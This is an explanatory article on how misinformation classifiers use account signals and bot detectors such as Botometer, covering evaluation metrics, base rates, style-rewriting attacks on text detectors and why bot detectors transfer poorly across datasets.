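# Bot and coordinated-account detection in misinformation classifiers: what account signals add and where they fail

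## What misinformation classifiers do and why they look at accounts

A misinformation classifier is a program that estimates whether a post, claim or article is false. Misinformation here means false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it intends to deceive. *Combating Fake News* (Sharma, Qian and colleagues, 2018) uses the word only for falsehoods that people spread by mistake and calls the deliberate kind disinformation. The broad sense suits classifiers better, since a program that processes posts cannot observe anyone's intent.

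Some classifiers use only the text of an item. Others also use account signals, which are measurements of the accounts that post and share the item, such as their age, posting times and connections to one another. Researchers collect these signals largely because they suspect that bots and trolls push false stories more than true ones. Bots are accounts run wholly or largely by software. Trolls are accounts whose human owners hide who they are or whom they work for to manipulate discussion.

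Building a classifier starts with labelled examples, items that somebody has already judged true or false. The labels usually come from fact-checking websites such as PolitiFact and Snopes, as Sharma and colleagues note, so they reflect what those sites' staff chose to check and how they graded it. Developers then describe each example by its features, which are numbers: how many exclamation marks the text contains, say, or how many days ago the author opened the account. Training gives each feature a weight, and adjusts the weights until the program's output matches the labels as closely as it can. In logistic regression, one of the simplest designs, the program multiplies each feature x by its weight w, adds the products to a constant b, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

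p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Neural networks learn their own features from raw text but typically output the same kind of number. A newer method skips the training and asks a large language model whether an article is real or fake.

The output p is an estimated probability that the item is false, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the classifier flags it. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags posts that score 0.55 and 0.97, but with a threshold of 0.9 it flags only the post at 0.97. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

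### Counting the mistakes

A classifier's performance depends partly on the base rate, the share of all posts that are false. Science Feedback, a non-profit that runs fact-checks by scientists, measured it on six platforms in October 2025. For *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, fact-checkers annotated random samples of public-interest posts from France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, with widely seen posts more likely to be sampled. They found false or misleading information in 25% of posts on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn.

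At X's rate, 110 of 1,000 posts would be false. A hypothetical classifier flags 80% of those and 10% of the true posts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 88 | 22 | 110 |
| True posts | 89 | 801 | 890 |
| Total | 177 | 823 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are false, here 88 of 177, or 50%. Recall is the share of false posts that the classifier flags, here 88 of 110, or 80%. Accuracy, the share of all posts that it sorts correctly, is 88.9%, but a program that never flags anything would score 89%. Google similarly warns developers in its teaching material that a useless model reaches 99% accuracy when the rare class makes up 1% of cases. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracy on each class. The classifier gets 80% of false posts and 90% of true ones right, so its balanced accuracy is 85%, while the program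 that never flags anything gets 50%, the same as guessing.

These measures all depend on the threshold, but AUC does not. It is the chance that the classifier gives a random false post a higher score than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

AUC and balanced accuracy don't change with the base rate, but precision does. If the imaginary classifier were used on LinkedIn, where 10 posts in 1,000 are false, it would flag 8 false posts and 99 true ones. Its precision would drop from 50% to about 7%, though its balanced accuracy would still be 85%. On TikTok its precision would be 73%. A detector with an excellent AUC can therefore be wrong about most of what it flags, and its precision falls as its target becomes rarer.

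### Why text is a weak guide

Text-based classifiers rely heavily on style, because fabricated articles often differ in tone from ordinary reporting. But anyone can rewrite a false article in the style of a respectable newspaper, and a language model can do it for cents. Wu and colleagues showed in 2024 that such rewriting cut trained detectors' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to about 38%.

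Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested the same style-rewriting attack on three language models that had no special training for the task. False stories were rewritten in the style of CNN or The New York Times, and true ones in the style of the National Enquirer or The Sun. Across three collections of news, the most damaging set of rewrites pushed every model's accuracy below 50%. On one collection, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy fell from 87% to 37%. The models were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as they had been in their right ones, so a low confidence score would not have prompted anyone to check.

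When Singh and colleagues rewrote articles in a neutral or objective tone, the models did about as well as before. Nearly all the drop in performance came from sensational and emotional rewrites. They suggest that an alarmist tone makes every article look fake, which would put most of the errors on true stories, but they did not break the errors down by class, so this is still a guess. GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, and the three models tested were small ones from 2023 and 2024, so stronger models may do better. There is other evidence of false alarms on true stories, however. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which detectors marked genuine articles as fake after a language model had paraphrased them.

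Some falsehoods can't be detected from an article's style or by checking its statements one at a time. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) deals with articles that read smoothly and describe real events but imply the wrong order.

A classifier can get around these problems by searching for outside evidence, but for breaking news there often is none yet. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity*, collected 3,487 news items from June 2024 to September 2025 and ran existing systems on them. Six detectors that use only an item's text and images scored between 49% and 57%, compared with 76% to 96% on three older collections. Three fact-checking systems that search for evidence answered "Not Enough Information" for 33%, 46% and 50% of the items.

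The size of that first drop can't be attributed to newness alone, because it also reflects how the false items were made. Wei and colleagues had a language model alter true articles, for instance by changing a name, a place or a date. Many of the false items must therefore read much like true ones, and a detector that relies on style would do badly on them whatever their age. The fact-checkers' non-answers are better evidence on newness, although Wei and colleagues also hid each story's original source from the search, which left less to find than there would be in practice.

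### What the accounts add

If the text gives little away, the accounts around it may give more. Account signals fall into four groups:

- Profile data: the age of the account, whether the platform has verified it, how many posts it has made, how many accounts follow it and how many it follows.
- Posting times: posts per day, the hours of activity, the gaps between one post and the next.
- Connections: who follows whom, and which accounts share the same posts or links.
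- Engagement counts: likes, reposts and replies, sometimes set against the account's usual numbers.

Fake news researchers were slow to adopt account features. The survey *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (2017) found few papers that used them, and took its list of such features from related work on rumours. *The Role of User Profile for Fake News Detection* (2019) reported that profile features alone made a significant contribution on two datasets.

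The text and the author's profile are available when a post is published, while records of spread and engagement take time to build up (*FR-Detect*, 2021). A classifier that relies on those records can only classify the post later, perhaps after most readers have seen it.

These numbers don't measure truth, so they help only to the extent that the accounts around false posts differ from the accounts around true ones, and those differences can be inconsistent. *FakeNewsNet* (2018), a widely used collection of news stories and the Twitter activity around them, contains political stories that PolitiFact checked and celebrity stories from GossipCop. In both halves, account age differed significantly between people who shared false stories and people who shared true ones, but in opposite directions. A classifier trained on the political half could therefore misjudge stories in the celebrity half.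 *How Social Context Helps*, a textbook chapter that draws on the same collection, nonetheless reports that sharers of false news had registered earlier in both halves.

Engagement looks more promising as a signal in Science Feedback's figures. On X, low-credibility accounts drew about ten times as many interactions per post as high-credibility accounts, for the same number of followers. The ratio was about two on TikTok, and there was no significant difference on LinkedIn. These figures describe accounts that often post falsehoods and don't show whether a given post is false.

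### Automated, coordinated, inauthentic, false

People who write about "bots spreading fake news" tend to conflate four properties, each of which can occur without the other three. An account is automated if software runs it entirely or mostly. Accounts are coordinated if their actions match more closely than independent users' actions would. An account or group is inauthentic if it misrepresents who is behind it. A post is false if its claims are untrue or misleading.

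Automation, coordination, inauthenticity and falsehood can each occur without the others. A weather bot with "bot" in its name that posts hourly forecasts is only automated. Fan club members who agree to post the same hashtag at eight o'clock on a singer's birthday are coordinated, but they type the posts themselves, under their own names, and claim nothing untrue. If a political consultancy pays a writer to pose as a retired nurse and post accurate stories about hospital closures, the persona is inauthentic, but a person writes the posts and the stories are true. A man who tells his friends, under his own name, that a home remedy cures flu is making a false claim, but he isn't automated, coordinated or posing as someone else.

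Platforms treat inauthentic accounts as a problem in their own right. Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that the company had taken down more than 50 networks for coordinated inauthentic behaviour in the past year. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, covers networks under common control that deceive the company or its users about the identity or origin of an audience or of whoever the accounts represent, and applies "agnostic of content or ideology". Meta therefore removes accounts under this policy for deceiving people about identity or origin, whether or not they also spread falsehoods.

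Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, set out fourteen combinations of distorted content, distorted actors, coordination and concealment, with an example of each. The examples include bots that amplify sound public health information and a conspiracy theorist who promotes pseudo-science under his own identity. Malkamäki and colleagues rate both as unlikely to be strategic manipulation, which is reasonable when the aim is to find manipulation. But a misinformation classifier has to tell them apart, because the bots' posts are true and the conspiracy theorist's are false. A classifier that trusted account signals would tend to get both wrong.

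Coordination is also hard to tell from coincidence. Malkamäki and colleagues point out that thousands of people may post about the same event within minutes because it has just happened. Software can measure how closely accounts match, but a match does not show that anyone arranged it.

### The reasoning under test

The case for account signals rests on the inference that a post is more likely to be false if suspicious accounts push it. Of the 1,000 posts from X, 11% were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that suspicious accounts pushed 30% of the false posts and 10% of the true ones. They would then have pushed 33 false posts and 89 true ones, so 27% of the posts they pushed would be false. A classifier could use the difference between 11% and 27%, though nearly three in four of the posts those accounts pushed would still be true.

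The inference holds only if three things are true, and each is a question for evidence.

In the example, somebody knew which accounts were suspicious, but a real system has to estimate this, for instance from a bot score, which rates how much an account resembles known bots, or from a similarity network, which links accounts whose sharing is unusually alike. If the system correctly marks half of the posts that suspicious accounts push and wrongly marks a tenth of the rest, it marks about 24 false posts and 125 true ones. The share of false posts among those marked then falls from 27% to 16%. Ordinary identification errors therefore remove most of the advantage before the classifier combines the account signal with the text.

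The 27% share of false posts depends entirely on the assumption that suspicious accounts push false posts at three times the rate of true ones. If they push both at the same rate, the share is 11%, the base rate, and even a perfect list of bots would not help a classifier identify false posts. Meta removes deceptive networks whatever they post, so the accounts it has removed do not necessarily push false posts at a much higher rate than true ones.

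Training data record how suspicious accounts behaved in the past, but operators can change that behavior. If an operator edits the profile, posts more slowly, or hands the sharing over to accounts that look ordinary, a classifier that learned the old pattern will fail to flag the new posts. The text of a false story has the same weakness, as the rewriting attacks show, so the practical issue is whether account behavior or text is harder for an operator to disguise.

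## How a single account is scored as a bot

A bot detector reduces an account's public record to numbers and compares them with those of accounts that people have already labelled as bots or humans to produce a bot score. The earliest detectors instead used handwritten rules, for instance that an account is probably a bot if it posts very often or follows far more accounts than follow it back. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) cites such rules from 2010 onwards. Bots could pass them by posting less or varying their activity, and some genuine users failed them. Researchers then switched to classifiers, which they train in the same way as misinformation classifiers, except that each example is an account labelled "bot" or "human".

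### From the account to a set of numbers

Most of this research is on Twitter, now X. A detector there can use an account's profile, its recent posts with their times, and its neighbours, meaning the accounts it follows (which Twitter calls "friends") or interacts with.

Holt20483917 is an invented account that is 250 days old, has posted 7,500 times, follows 1,800 accounts and has 120 followers. The table lists its features beside averages that Katyal (2026) computed in *Account-history features for social bot detection* for 2,432 Twitter accounts, of which reviewers had labelled 1,387 as human and 1,045 as bots by hand.

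| Feature | Formula | Holt20483917 | Average human | Average bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | posts ÷ age in days | 7,500 ÷ 250 = 30 | 4.8 | 25.7 |
| Friends-to-followers ratio | friends ÷ followers | 1,800 ÷ 120 = 15 | 1.5 | 14.6 |
| Digit share of the handle | digits ÷ characters | 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Entropy of the gaps between posts | −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ | 0.57 bits | – | – |

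Entropy measures how evenly a set of observations spreads over several categories. For the gaps between an account's posts, the categories are bins of gap length, and entropy is computed from the share of gaps in each bin. Holt's last 21 posts have 20 gaps between them: 18 of about half an hour, one of two hours and one of seven. With bins for under ten minutes, ten minutes to an hour, one to six hours and over six hours, the shares are 0, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives 0.57 bits. A user with 5, 6, 5 and 4 gaps in those bins would have an entropy of 1.99 bits, almost the maximum of 2 for four bins. Low entropy suggests that the posts run on a timer, although a person who schedules posts with an app would produce it too.

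Some of these features separate bots from humans less well than their averages suggest. The standard deviation of posts per day among the bots is 141, more than five times the average, so a few extremely active accounts probably explain much of the difference. The digit share barely differs between the two groups. Twitter automatically generates handles made of a name followed by a long number, which many people think of as the mark of a bot. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots*, found such handles on 8.8% of accounts in a large sample of ordinary Twitter activity. Account age separated the groups best in Katyal's data, with the bots averaging 1,429 days old and the humans 2,420.

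Detectors also measure what an account writes. Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring social bots*, collected features from earlier papers, including the number of links and hashtags in the profile description, several readability scores for the description, and whether the name contains "bot". Sentiment features record how positive or negative the posts are. Lopez-Joya and colleagues left out features of the surrounding network because many datasets don't include the connections between accounts and computing such features on a large network is slow.

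### From the numbers to a score

Many detectors use a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. To build one, the training program tries many tests on the labelled accounts, keeps the one that best separates bots from humans, and repeats this within each of the two groups.

Decision trees often use Gini impurity to choose the best test for splitting accounts into groups. It equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of bots in a group. It is 0.5 when half the group are bots and 0 when the group is all bots or all humans. Suppose 500 of 1,000 training accounts are bots and the test is "more than 20 posts per day". If 300 accounts pass and 240 of those are bots, p is 0.8 and the group's impurity is 0.32. Among the other 700 accounts, 260 are bots, so the impurity is 0.47. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.42, down from 0.5 before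 the split. Both groups are still mixed, so the tree needs more tests.

A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its training accounts. In a forest, each tree gets its own random sample of the accounts and, at each step, a random selection of the features, so that different trees make different mistakes. The program runs a new account through every tree and counts how many classify it as a bot. Katyal's forest had 300 trees. If 231 of them classified Holt20483917 as a bot, its score would be 231 ÷ 300, or 0.77.

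Katyal's forest reached an AUC of 0.977 using only account features, without post text. But the humans in that collection were unusual because about 46% of them had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. Elmas found a badge on only 0.35% of accounts in the sample of ordinary activity. A classifier could therefore do well on Katyal's accounts partly by telling prominent people and organisations from everyone else.

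### Botometer

The most widely used detector of this kind is Botometer, from the Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) at Indiana University. It opened to the public in May 2014 as BotOrNot, and *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes the system. By 2022 it was handling about a quarter of a million queries a day, according to *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a tutorial by members of the team.

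For each account, Botometer fetched the 200 most recent tweets and other users' tweets that mentioned it, and computed more than 1,000 features in six groups:

- User profile: for example the length of the handle, the age of the account, and whether it still has the default picture.
- Friends: characteristics of the accounts it interacts with.
- Network: the pattern of links that its retweets and mentions form.
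- Temporal: the timing of its posts.
- Content and language: for example the numbers of nouns, verbs and adjectives.
- Sentiment: the emotional tone of its posts.

Until 2020 a single forest turned these features into a score. Version 4 replaced it with one specialised forest for each type of bot and one for humans, on the reasoning that humans behave much alike while bots differ by type. It also gives a separate score for each type. *Botometer V4* (2020), the announcement from CNetS, the Indiana research centre that built it, lists the types as fake followers, spammers, financial bots, self-declared bots, "astroturf" accounts (mainly political bots) and a category for the remainder. Because the language and sentiment features assume English, Botometer gives a second overall score without them for accounts that post in other languages.

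The raw score runs from 0 to 1. According to Yang and colleagues, it only ranks accounts, so one at 0.7 is more bot-like than one at 0.3. Users often mistake it for a probability and take 0.7 to mean a 70% chance that the account is a bot. To discourage this misreading, the website displays the score on a scale from 0 to 5.

Botometer's Complete Automation Probability (CAP) estimates the share of bots among all accounts with a given score or higher. In the tutorial's example, a raw score of 0.96 corresponds to a CAP of 90%, so one in ten accounts at or above that score would be human. CAP depends on the base rate of bots that the team assumes. For example, if a cut-off catches half of all bots and wrongly flags 1% of humans, 90% of the accounts above it are bots when bots make up 15% of all accounts, but only 72% are when bots make up 5%. Yang and colleagues call the remaining 10% in the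 tutorial's example a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of humans wrongly flagged, which is 1% in the hypothetical case.

Studies that count bots need a cut-off score, and the choice can reverse a result. Yang and colleagues collected 2,000 tweets about the cryptocurrency SHIB and 2,000 about Apple shares. With a cut-off of 0.5, likely bots had posted a larger share of the SHIB tweets than of the Apple tweets. With a cut-off of 0.7, their share of the Apple tweets was larger. Published cut-offs range from 0.25 to 0.76, according to the French study *Tu crois que c'est vrai* (2025). Yang and colleagues advise researchers to label a batch of accounts from their own data by hand and pick the cut-off that works best on those. *Social Bots* (2023), a guide for social scientists, recommends training a new classifier on such a batch where high accuracy matters.

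A faster model, BotometerLite, uses only the profile record. Twitter limited data requests from outside programs, so the full version could score only 43,200 accounts a day. Because Twitter attached a copy of the author's profile to every tweet, BotometerLite could score millions of accounts a day. It could also score old tweets using the profile as it stood when a researcher collected them. Yang and colleagues trained it on five of eight collections of labelled accounts, after finding that some collections contradicted one another and that this combination did well on every test. They still recommended the full version when it was fast enough.

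Botometer no longer scores accounts live. As Twitter restricted access to its data in 2023, checks by the public fell from about 520 a day in June to zero by early July, according to Elmas. The project returned in 2024 as Botometer X, an archive. Its scores are BotometerLite scores calculated in advance from data collected before June 2023, according to the notes for its software package, *botometer*. Indiana University's data catalogue entry, *Botometer Pro Api*, states that users can get new scores if they supply the data themselves. An account opened after mid-2023 has no archived score, and an older account's score describes its behaviour before June 2023. Two related tools from the same laboratory, BotAmp and BotSlayer, are unavailable, according to OSoMe's *Archived Projects*.

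Researchers still use Botometer, some with extra checks. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) counts an account as a bot only if Botometer and at least one separately trained model both flag it, and labels some accounts "unknown".

### Matching sequences of actions

Botometer has to learn from labelled bots. Stefano Cresci and colleagues developed a method that instead compares accounts with one another and looks for behaviour that is too similar to be independent. They called it digital DNA because it writes an account's history as a string of letters, such as A for an original post, C for a reply and T for a retweet. Three invented accounts might have these strings:

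- CATTATTCTTAC
- TTATTCTTCAAT
- ACCATTATTCTT

The longest unbroken stretch that all three accounts share is TTATTCTT, with 8 letters. The first and third share a longer one, CATTATTCTT, with 10. Real accounts have much longer strings, and for every group size k, the program finds the longest stretch that at least k accounts share. Among independent people, this length drops quickly as k grows. If some of the accounts run the same script, it stays long until k exceeds the number of those accounts and then falls steeply. The program labels as bots the accounts that share the long stretch found just before the steep fall.

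A method that matches accounts by their strings of actions can't detect a bot if the data contains no similar account. It can also match ordinary people by accident if they do only one thing, since anyone who only retweets has a string made entirely of Ts. Lopez-Joya and colleagues describe a method that uses the timing of retweets instead of the order of actions. A neural network compresses each account's retweet times into a few numbers, and a clustering program then groups accounts whose numbers are close.

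Ferrara writes that methods without labels can find new kinds of bots that trained classifiers miss. *Botometer 101*, which Ferrara co-wrote, describes these methods as detecting only behaviours their designers chose in advance. Both can be right, because a method like Digital DNA can detect a new, unlabelled group of bots, but only if the bots perform the same actions in the same order.

### Adding the neighbours

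Graph models take in an account's neighbours as well as the account itself. In a graph neural network, each account starts with a list of numbers that represents its profile and posts. The network then updates every list by mixing in those of the neighbours:

mᵥ = Σᵣ mean(Wᵣ hᵤ), over the neighbours u that have relation r to account v

new hᵥ = update(hᵥ, mᵥ)

Here hᵥ is the list for account v, and r is a type of relation, such as "follows" or "is a follower of". Wᵣ is a table of weights that the network learns for that relation, so following a bot can count for more than having one as a follower. As a simplified example, suppose each account has a single number and the network takes plain averages. An account with the value 0.4 follows three accounts with the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The neighbours average 0.8, and averaging that with the account's own value gives it a new value of 0.6.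 After another round, the value also depends on the neighbours' neighbours. A final layer turns the list into a bot score.

Models of this kind need datasets that include the links. Katyal attributes the main ones to Feng and colleagues. TwiBot-20, published in 2021, covers 229,573 users and about 33 million tweets. TwiBot-22, published in 2022, has close to a million labelled accounts and several types of relation.

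Links between accounts can be a poor guide to which ones are bots when profiles and posts are left out. *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025) reports results for older methods that mainly spread known labels from account to account along these links. One of them, SybilSCAR, was 90% accurate on Cresci-15, a collection from 2015, but 49% accurate on MGTAB, a newer benchmark, because it flagged almost no accounts there. Another, SybilWalk, was 50% accurate on MGTAB because it flagged nearly every account.

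### Benchmark scores

Botometer version 4 had an AUC of 0.99 when its team evaluated it several years ago. The team split the labelled accounts into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four, so the test accounts came from the same collections as the training accounts.

*Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which detectors classified accounts from a collection they had not trained on. On TwiBot-20, two graph networks, BotRGCN and RGT, averaged 63% and 70% accuracy, and their results varied widely between runs. The researchers' own system, in which a language model summarises each account's posts and a second, smaller model learns from the summaries and profiles, reached 80%, but it had 13 collections to learn from while the graph networks had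 one. When the researchers only prompted GPT-5.4-nano, one of OpenAI's small models, to classify the accounts, it scored 47.5%, no better than guessing.

### What the score measures

Davis and colleagues defined the score from the start as the extent to which an account "exhibits similarity to the known characteristics of social bots". The score therefore depends on which bots are known. The 14 collections that Yang and colleagues list as training data for version 4 contain 37,575 bots, of which 17,882 come from a single collection of spam bots. The two collections of mainly political bots contain 567, or 1.5% of the total. Accounts in a political operation may thus get low scores if they don't act like spammers, even if software runs all of them. Of the 26,442 human accounts in the training data, 5,918 belong to celebrities.

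The training labels are uncertain as well. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed working definition of a social bot, and that experts can't always classify accounts that mix human and automated activity. For example, a person might write the posts and use a script to publish them from twenty accounts. Such accounts tend to score around 0.5. When Botometer asked users for feedback, 897 of the 5,710 responses that Elmas analysed called the account a cyborg, meaning part human and part bot.

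Humans who post a lot can get high bot scores. *Tu crois que c'est vrai* used Botometer on a sample of extremely active Twitter users who shared fake news. The researchers then looked at all 272 profiles that scored above 0.4 and suspected only 11 of being bots. This is a problem for a misinformation classifier because a bot score may partly reflect how much people post, and the heaviest sharers of false stories are often the most active users.

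In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found no social bots among them. They concluded that such studies had measured only false positives. Yang and colleagues accuse unnamed critics of picking small sets of accounts with high error rates to discredit the whole field. Part of the dispute is about definitions. Gallwitz and Kreil describe social bots as automated accounts that malicious actors run to manipulate public opinion, while Yang and colleagues count any account that software partly controls, including harmless ones. Gallwitz and Kreil may also have missed some bots, since Elmas cites experiments in which people were poor at recognising automated accounts. But even if they missed many, the published studies would still have counted many humans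 as bots.

An account's score can also change over time. Yang and colleagues followed an account that posted about 16 tweets a week and saw its score fluctuate for more than a year. Such changes complicate comparisons of bot counts from different dates. In *Machine Learning-based Automatic Annotation and Detection of COVID-19 Fake News*, Akhtar, Masood and colleagues (2022) used BotometerLite and attributed about 10% of the misinformation tweets in their data to bots. They counted 5,315 bots in mid-2021 and 3,279 a year later, and inferred that bots are most active during a crisis. Suspended accounts, or scores that drifted across the cut-off, could have produced some of that decline.

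Even a correct bot score is not evidence that an account is deceptive or that its posts are false. None of Botometer's features compares a post with the facts. The Reddit bots in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) are mostly benign, partly because malicious bots tend to disappear before enough users have identified them. Some moderate discussions or provide information on request. Reddit's own moderation bot, AutoModerator, has posted more than 600 million comments, and a good detector should give it a very high score.

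## Why bot detectors do worse outside their test data

Botometer's AUC of 0.99, like the near-perfect scores of many other detectors, was measured on accounts from the same collections as the training accounts. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether these scores reflect real differences between bots and humans or quirks of the datasets in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*.

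### One yes-or-no test

One study trained small decision trees on each of eleven public Twitter datasets, with at most four yes-or-no tests in a row. On cresci-2017, one of the most widely used datasets, a tree with a single test classified 98% of the accounts correctly, two percentage points below a deep neural network. On TwiBot-20, checking only whether an account was verified gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best published result. The small tree trailed the best published detector by more than ten points on only one dataset, rtbust-2019.

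The tests that worked depended on how researchers had built the datasets. In cresci-2017, checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" nearly separated humans from bots. The human accounts came from research on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who had tweeted the word and asked about their situation. The researchers counted users who answered sensibly as human. The dataset's humans had therefore all tweeted about earthquakes, which its spam bots had little reason to do.

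TwiBot-20 started from well-known verified users and followed the links between accounts outwards. It labelled every verified account as human automatically, used crowdworkers to judge the rest, and discarded accounts on which they disagreed too much. In caverlee-2011, an account's creation date was an important clue because the researchers gathered spam accounts for about eight months from December 2009, and very few were more than a month old when collection began. A detector that relied on that date today would treat nearly every newer account as a bot.

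The exception, rtbust-2019, may also fit the pattern. Its builders identified bots by the suspicious timing of their retweets. The best published detector uses that timing, but Hays and colleagues did not have the data for it.

### Testing on unfamiliar datasets

If small trees do well because bots are easy to recognise, a detector trained on one dataset should also work on the others. Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on each dataset and tested it on each of the rest. The forests used only four counts, which nearly all the datasets include: followers, accounts followed, tweets, and Twitter lists the account is on. Most did no better than guessing on unfamiliar datasets. A few did worse, as can happen when bots are the busier accounts in one dataset and humans are in the other. Results were similar when each pair of datasets shared more features.

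They then trained a forest on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out.

| Dataset left out | Accounts in it | Balanced accuracy on the training datasets | Balanced accuracy on the left-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| caverlee-2011 | Accounts found with decoy profiles | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| yang-2013 | Spammers of malicious links, and other users | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| cresci-2015 | Fake followers and humans | 0.78 | 0.83 |
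| cresci-2017 | Spam bots, fake followers and humans | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| gilani-2017 | A sample of Twitter's live stream | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| midterm-2018 | Users of hashtags about the 2018 US elections | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| stock-2018 | Accounts that tweet about shares | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| rtbust-2019 | Users who retweeted Italian tweets | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| feedback-2019 | Accounts that Botometer's users reported as misclassified | 0.77 | 0.56 |
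| TwiBot-20 | Accounts connected to well-known users | 0.78 | 0.55 |

The random forest performed well on only three of the ten datasets. Two of these, cresci-2015 and cresci-2017, share some accounts, so the forest had already trained on part of the test data. Hays and colleagues attribute the good result on the third, midterm-2018, to similar methods of collection and labelling.

Botometer's designers attributed poor transfer to datasets containing different types of bot, and they gave version 4 a separate random forest for each type. Hays and colleagues found that datasets of the same type of bot also differ. A small decision tree could tell which of seven datasets a spam bot came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.14 for guessing. A single yes/no test could tell two collections of fake followers apart with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. Hays and colleagues concluded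 that adding even many more datasets would not help much if researchers kept collecting and labelling accounts in the same way.

### New botnets

Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018), in *LOBO* ("leave one botnet out"), tested how well a classifier detects kinds of bots that were missing from its training data. They assembled more than 1.5 million bots in about twenty classes, including 357,000 accounts that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels. To keep the largest classes from dominating, they drew 500 bots from each class that had enough and added an equal number of ordinary users. A classifier trained on every class was 94% accurate on average. When they left one class out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, it recognised an average of 57.5% of those bots.

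The results varied widely by class. The classifier recognised 98% of the "bursty bots", which tweet a few times right after they are created and then stop, although it had trained on none of them. It recognised only 2% of a group that spammed job offers, and under 1% of one group of "social spambots", which are designed to look like real users.

Adding a few examples of the new bots often solved the problem. With 16 of the job-offer bots in the training data, the classifier recognised 95% of the others, and with 16 of the social spambots it recognised 87%. For bots that researchers had caught with decoy accounts, 256 examples raised the share recognised only from 80% to 84%. Retraining can therefore be quick, but only after somebody has found some of the new bots by other means.

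### Recent attempts to improve transfer

The system from Qiao and colleagues, which reached 80% accuracy on TwiBot-20 without training on it, is designed to remove differences that come from how each dataset was collected. It puts each account's profile and the language model's summary of its posts into one standard format for all datasets. During training, a second component predicts which dataset each account came from, and training adjusts the main model to make that prediction harder, so that it relies less on clues peculiar to one dataset. Training also pushes the model to represent accounts with the same label similarly when they come from different datasets.

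These two training steps helped only a little. Without them, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.1% on TwiBot-20 and from 96.4% to 93.7% on Fox-2023, a collection of malicious bots that run on language models. Three earlier setups for adapting a detector to new data scored between 63% and 68% on TwiBot-20, no better than graph networks without adaptation.

The verified badge may also explain part of the 80%. The system's training data included separate collections of verified users and celebrities, so it could have learned that a badge means a human. Classifying accounts by the badge alone is right for 82% of those in TwiBot-20. Qiao and colleagues did not test the system without the badge, and a collection in which humans rarely have one would be a harder test.

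### Errors in the labels

All these experiments count a detector as right when it agrees with the label, and most of the labels come from people who judged whether an account was a bot. Hays and colleagues note that annotators often agree with one another, but that there is little evidence they are right. They cite experiments in which people tended to think accounts with opposing opinions were bots.

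According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the largest group of "bots" in Botometer's training data came from a study that called the accounts "content polluters" and never claimed they were automated. Other accounts were labeled bots because they had joined "follow trains", in which political activists follow one another to gain followers quickly. A detector trained on these labels will tend to flag activists.

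Detectors also give conflicting results. Echeverría and colleagues ran Botometer on up to 1,000 accounts from each of their classes. Fewer than 8% of the accounts from DeBot, a detector that looks for accounts with matching posting times, scored above 0.5. This doesn't show which detector was wrong, because DeBot's list is also a detector's output. The result for the bursty bots is clearer, because they all belong to one known botnet, and Botometer scored only 3% of them above 0.5.

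### Humans counted as bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer version 3 mostly on accounts that were clearly human or clearly bots. The humans were members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and most of the bots openly described themselves as bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also included a labelled set from Botometer's makers, and they collected scores daily for three months in 2019. The overall AUC was 0.85, compared with the 0.94 that Botometer's makers had reported. It was 0.93 for telling US politicians from bots, but 0.77 for telling German politicians from the same bots.

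Language probably explains part of that gap, and the training data may explain some of it. When Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on members of Congress in April 2018, 47% scored above 0.5. In May 2019 only 0.4% did, and they suspect that Botometer's makers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. That month Botometer still flagged 12% of the Nobel laureates and 18% of the Reuters journalists they tested.

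To see what the errors would mean in practice, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled their accounts so that 15% were bots, and applied a cut-off of 0.76 from an earlier study. Botometer's precision was 59% and its recall 20%. Among 100,000 accounts, it would catch 3,000 of the 15,000 bots and also flag about 2,100 humans. That is only 2.5% of the humans, but two in five of the flagged accounts. When the human accounts belonged to German politicians, precision was 24%.

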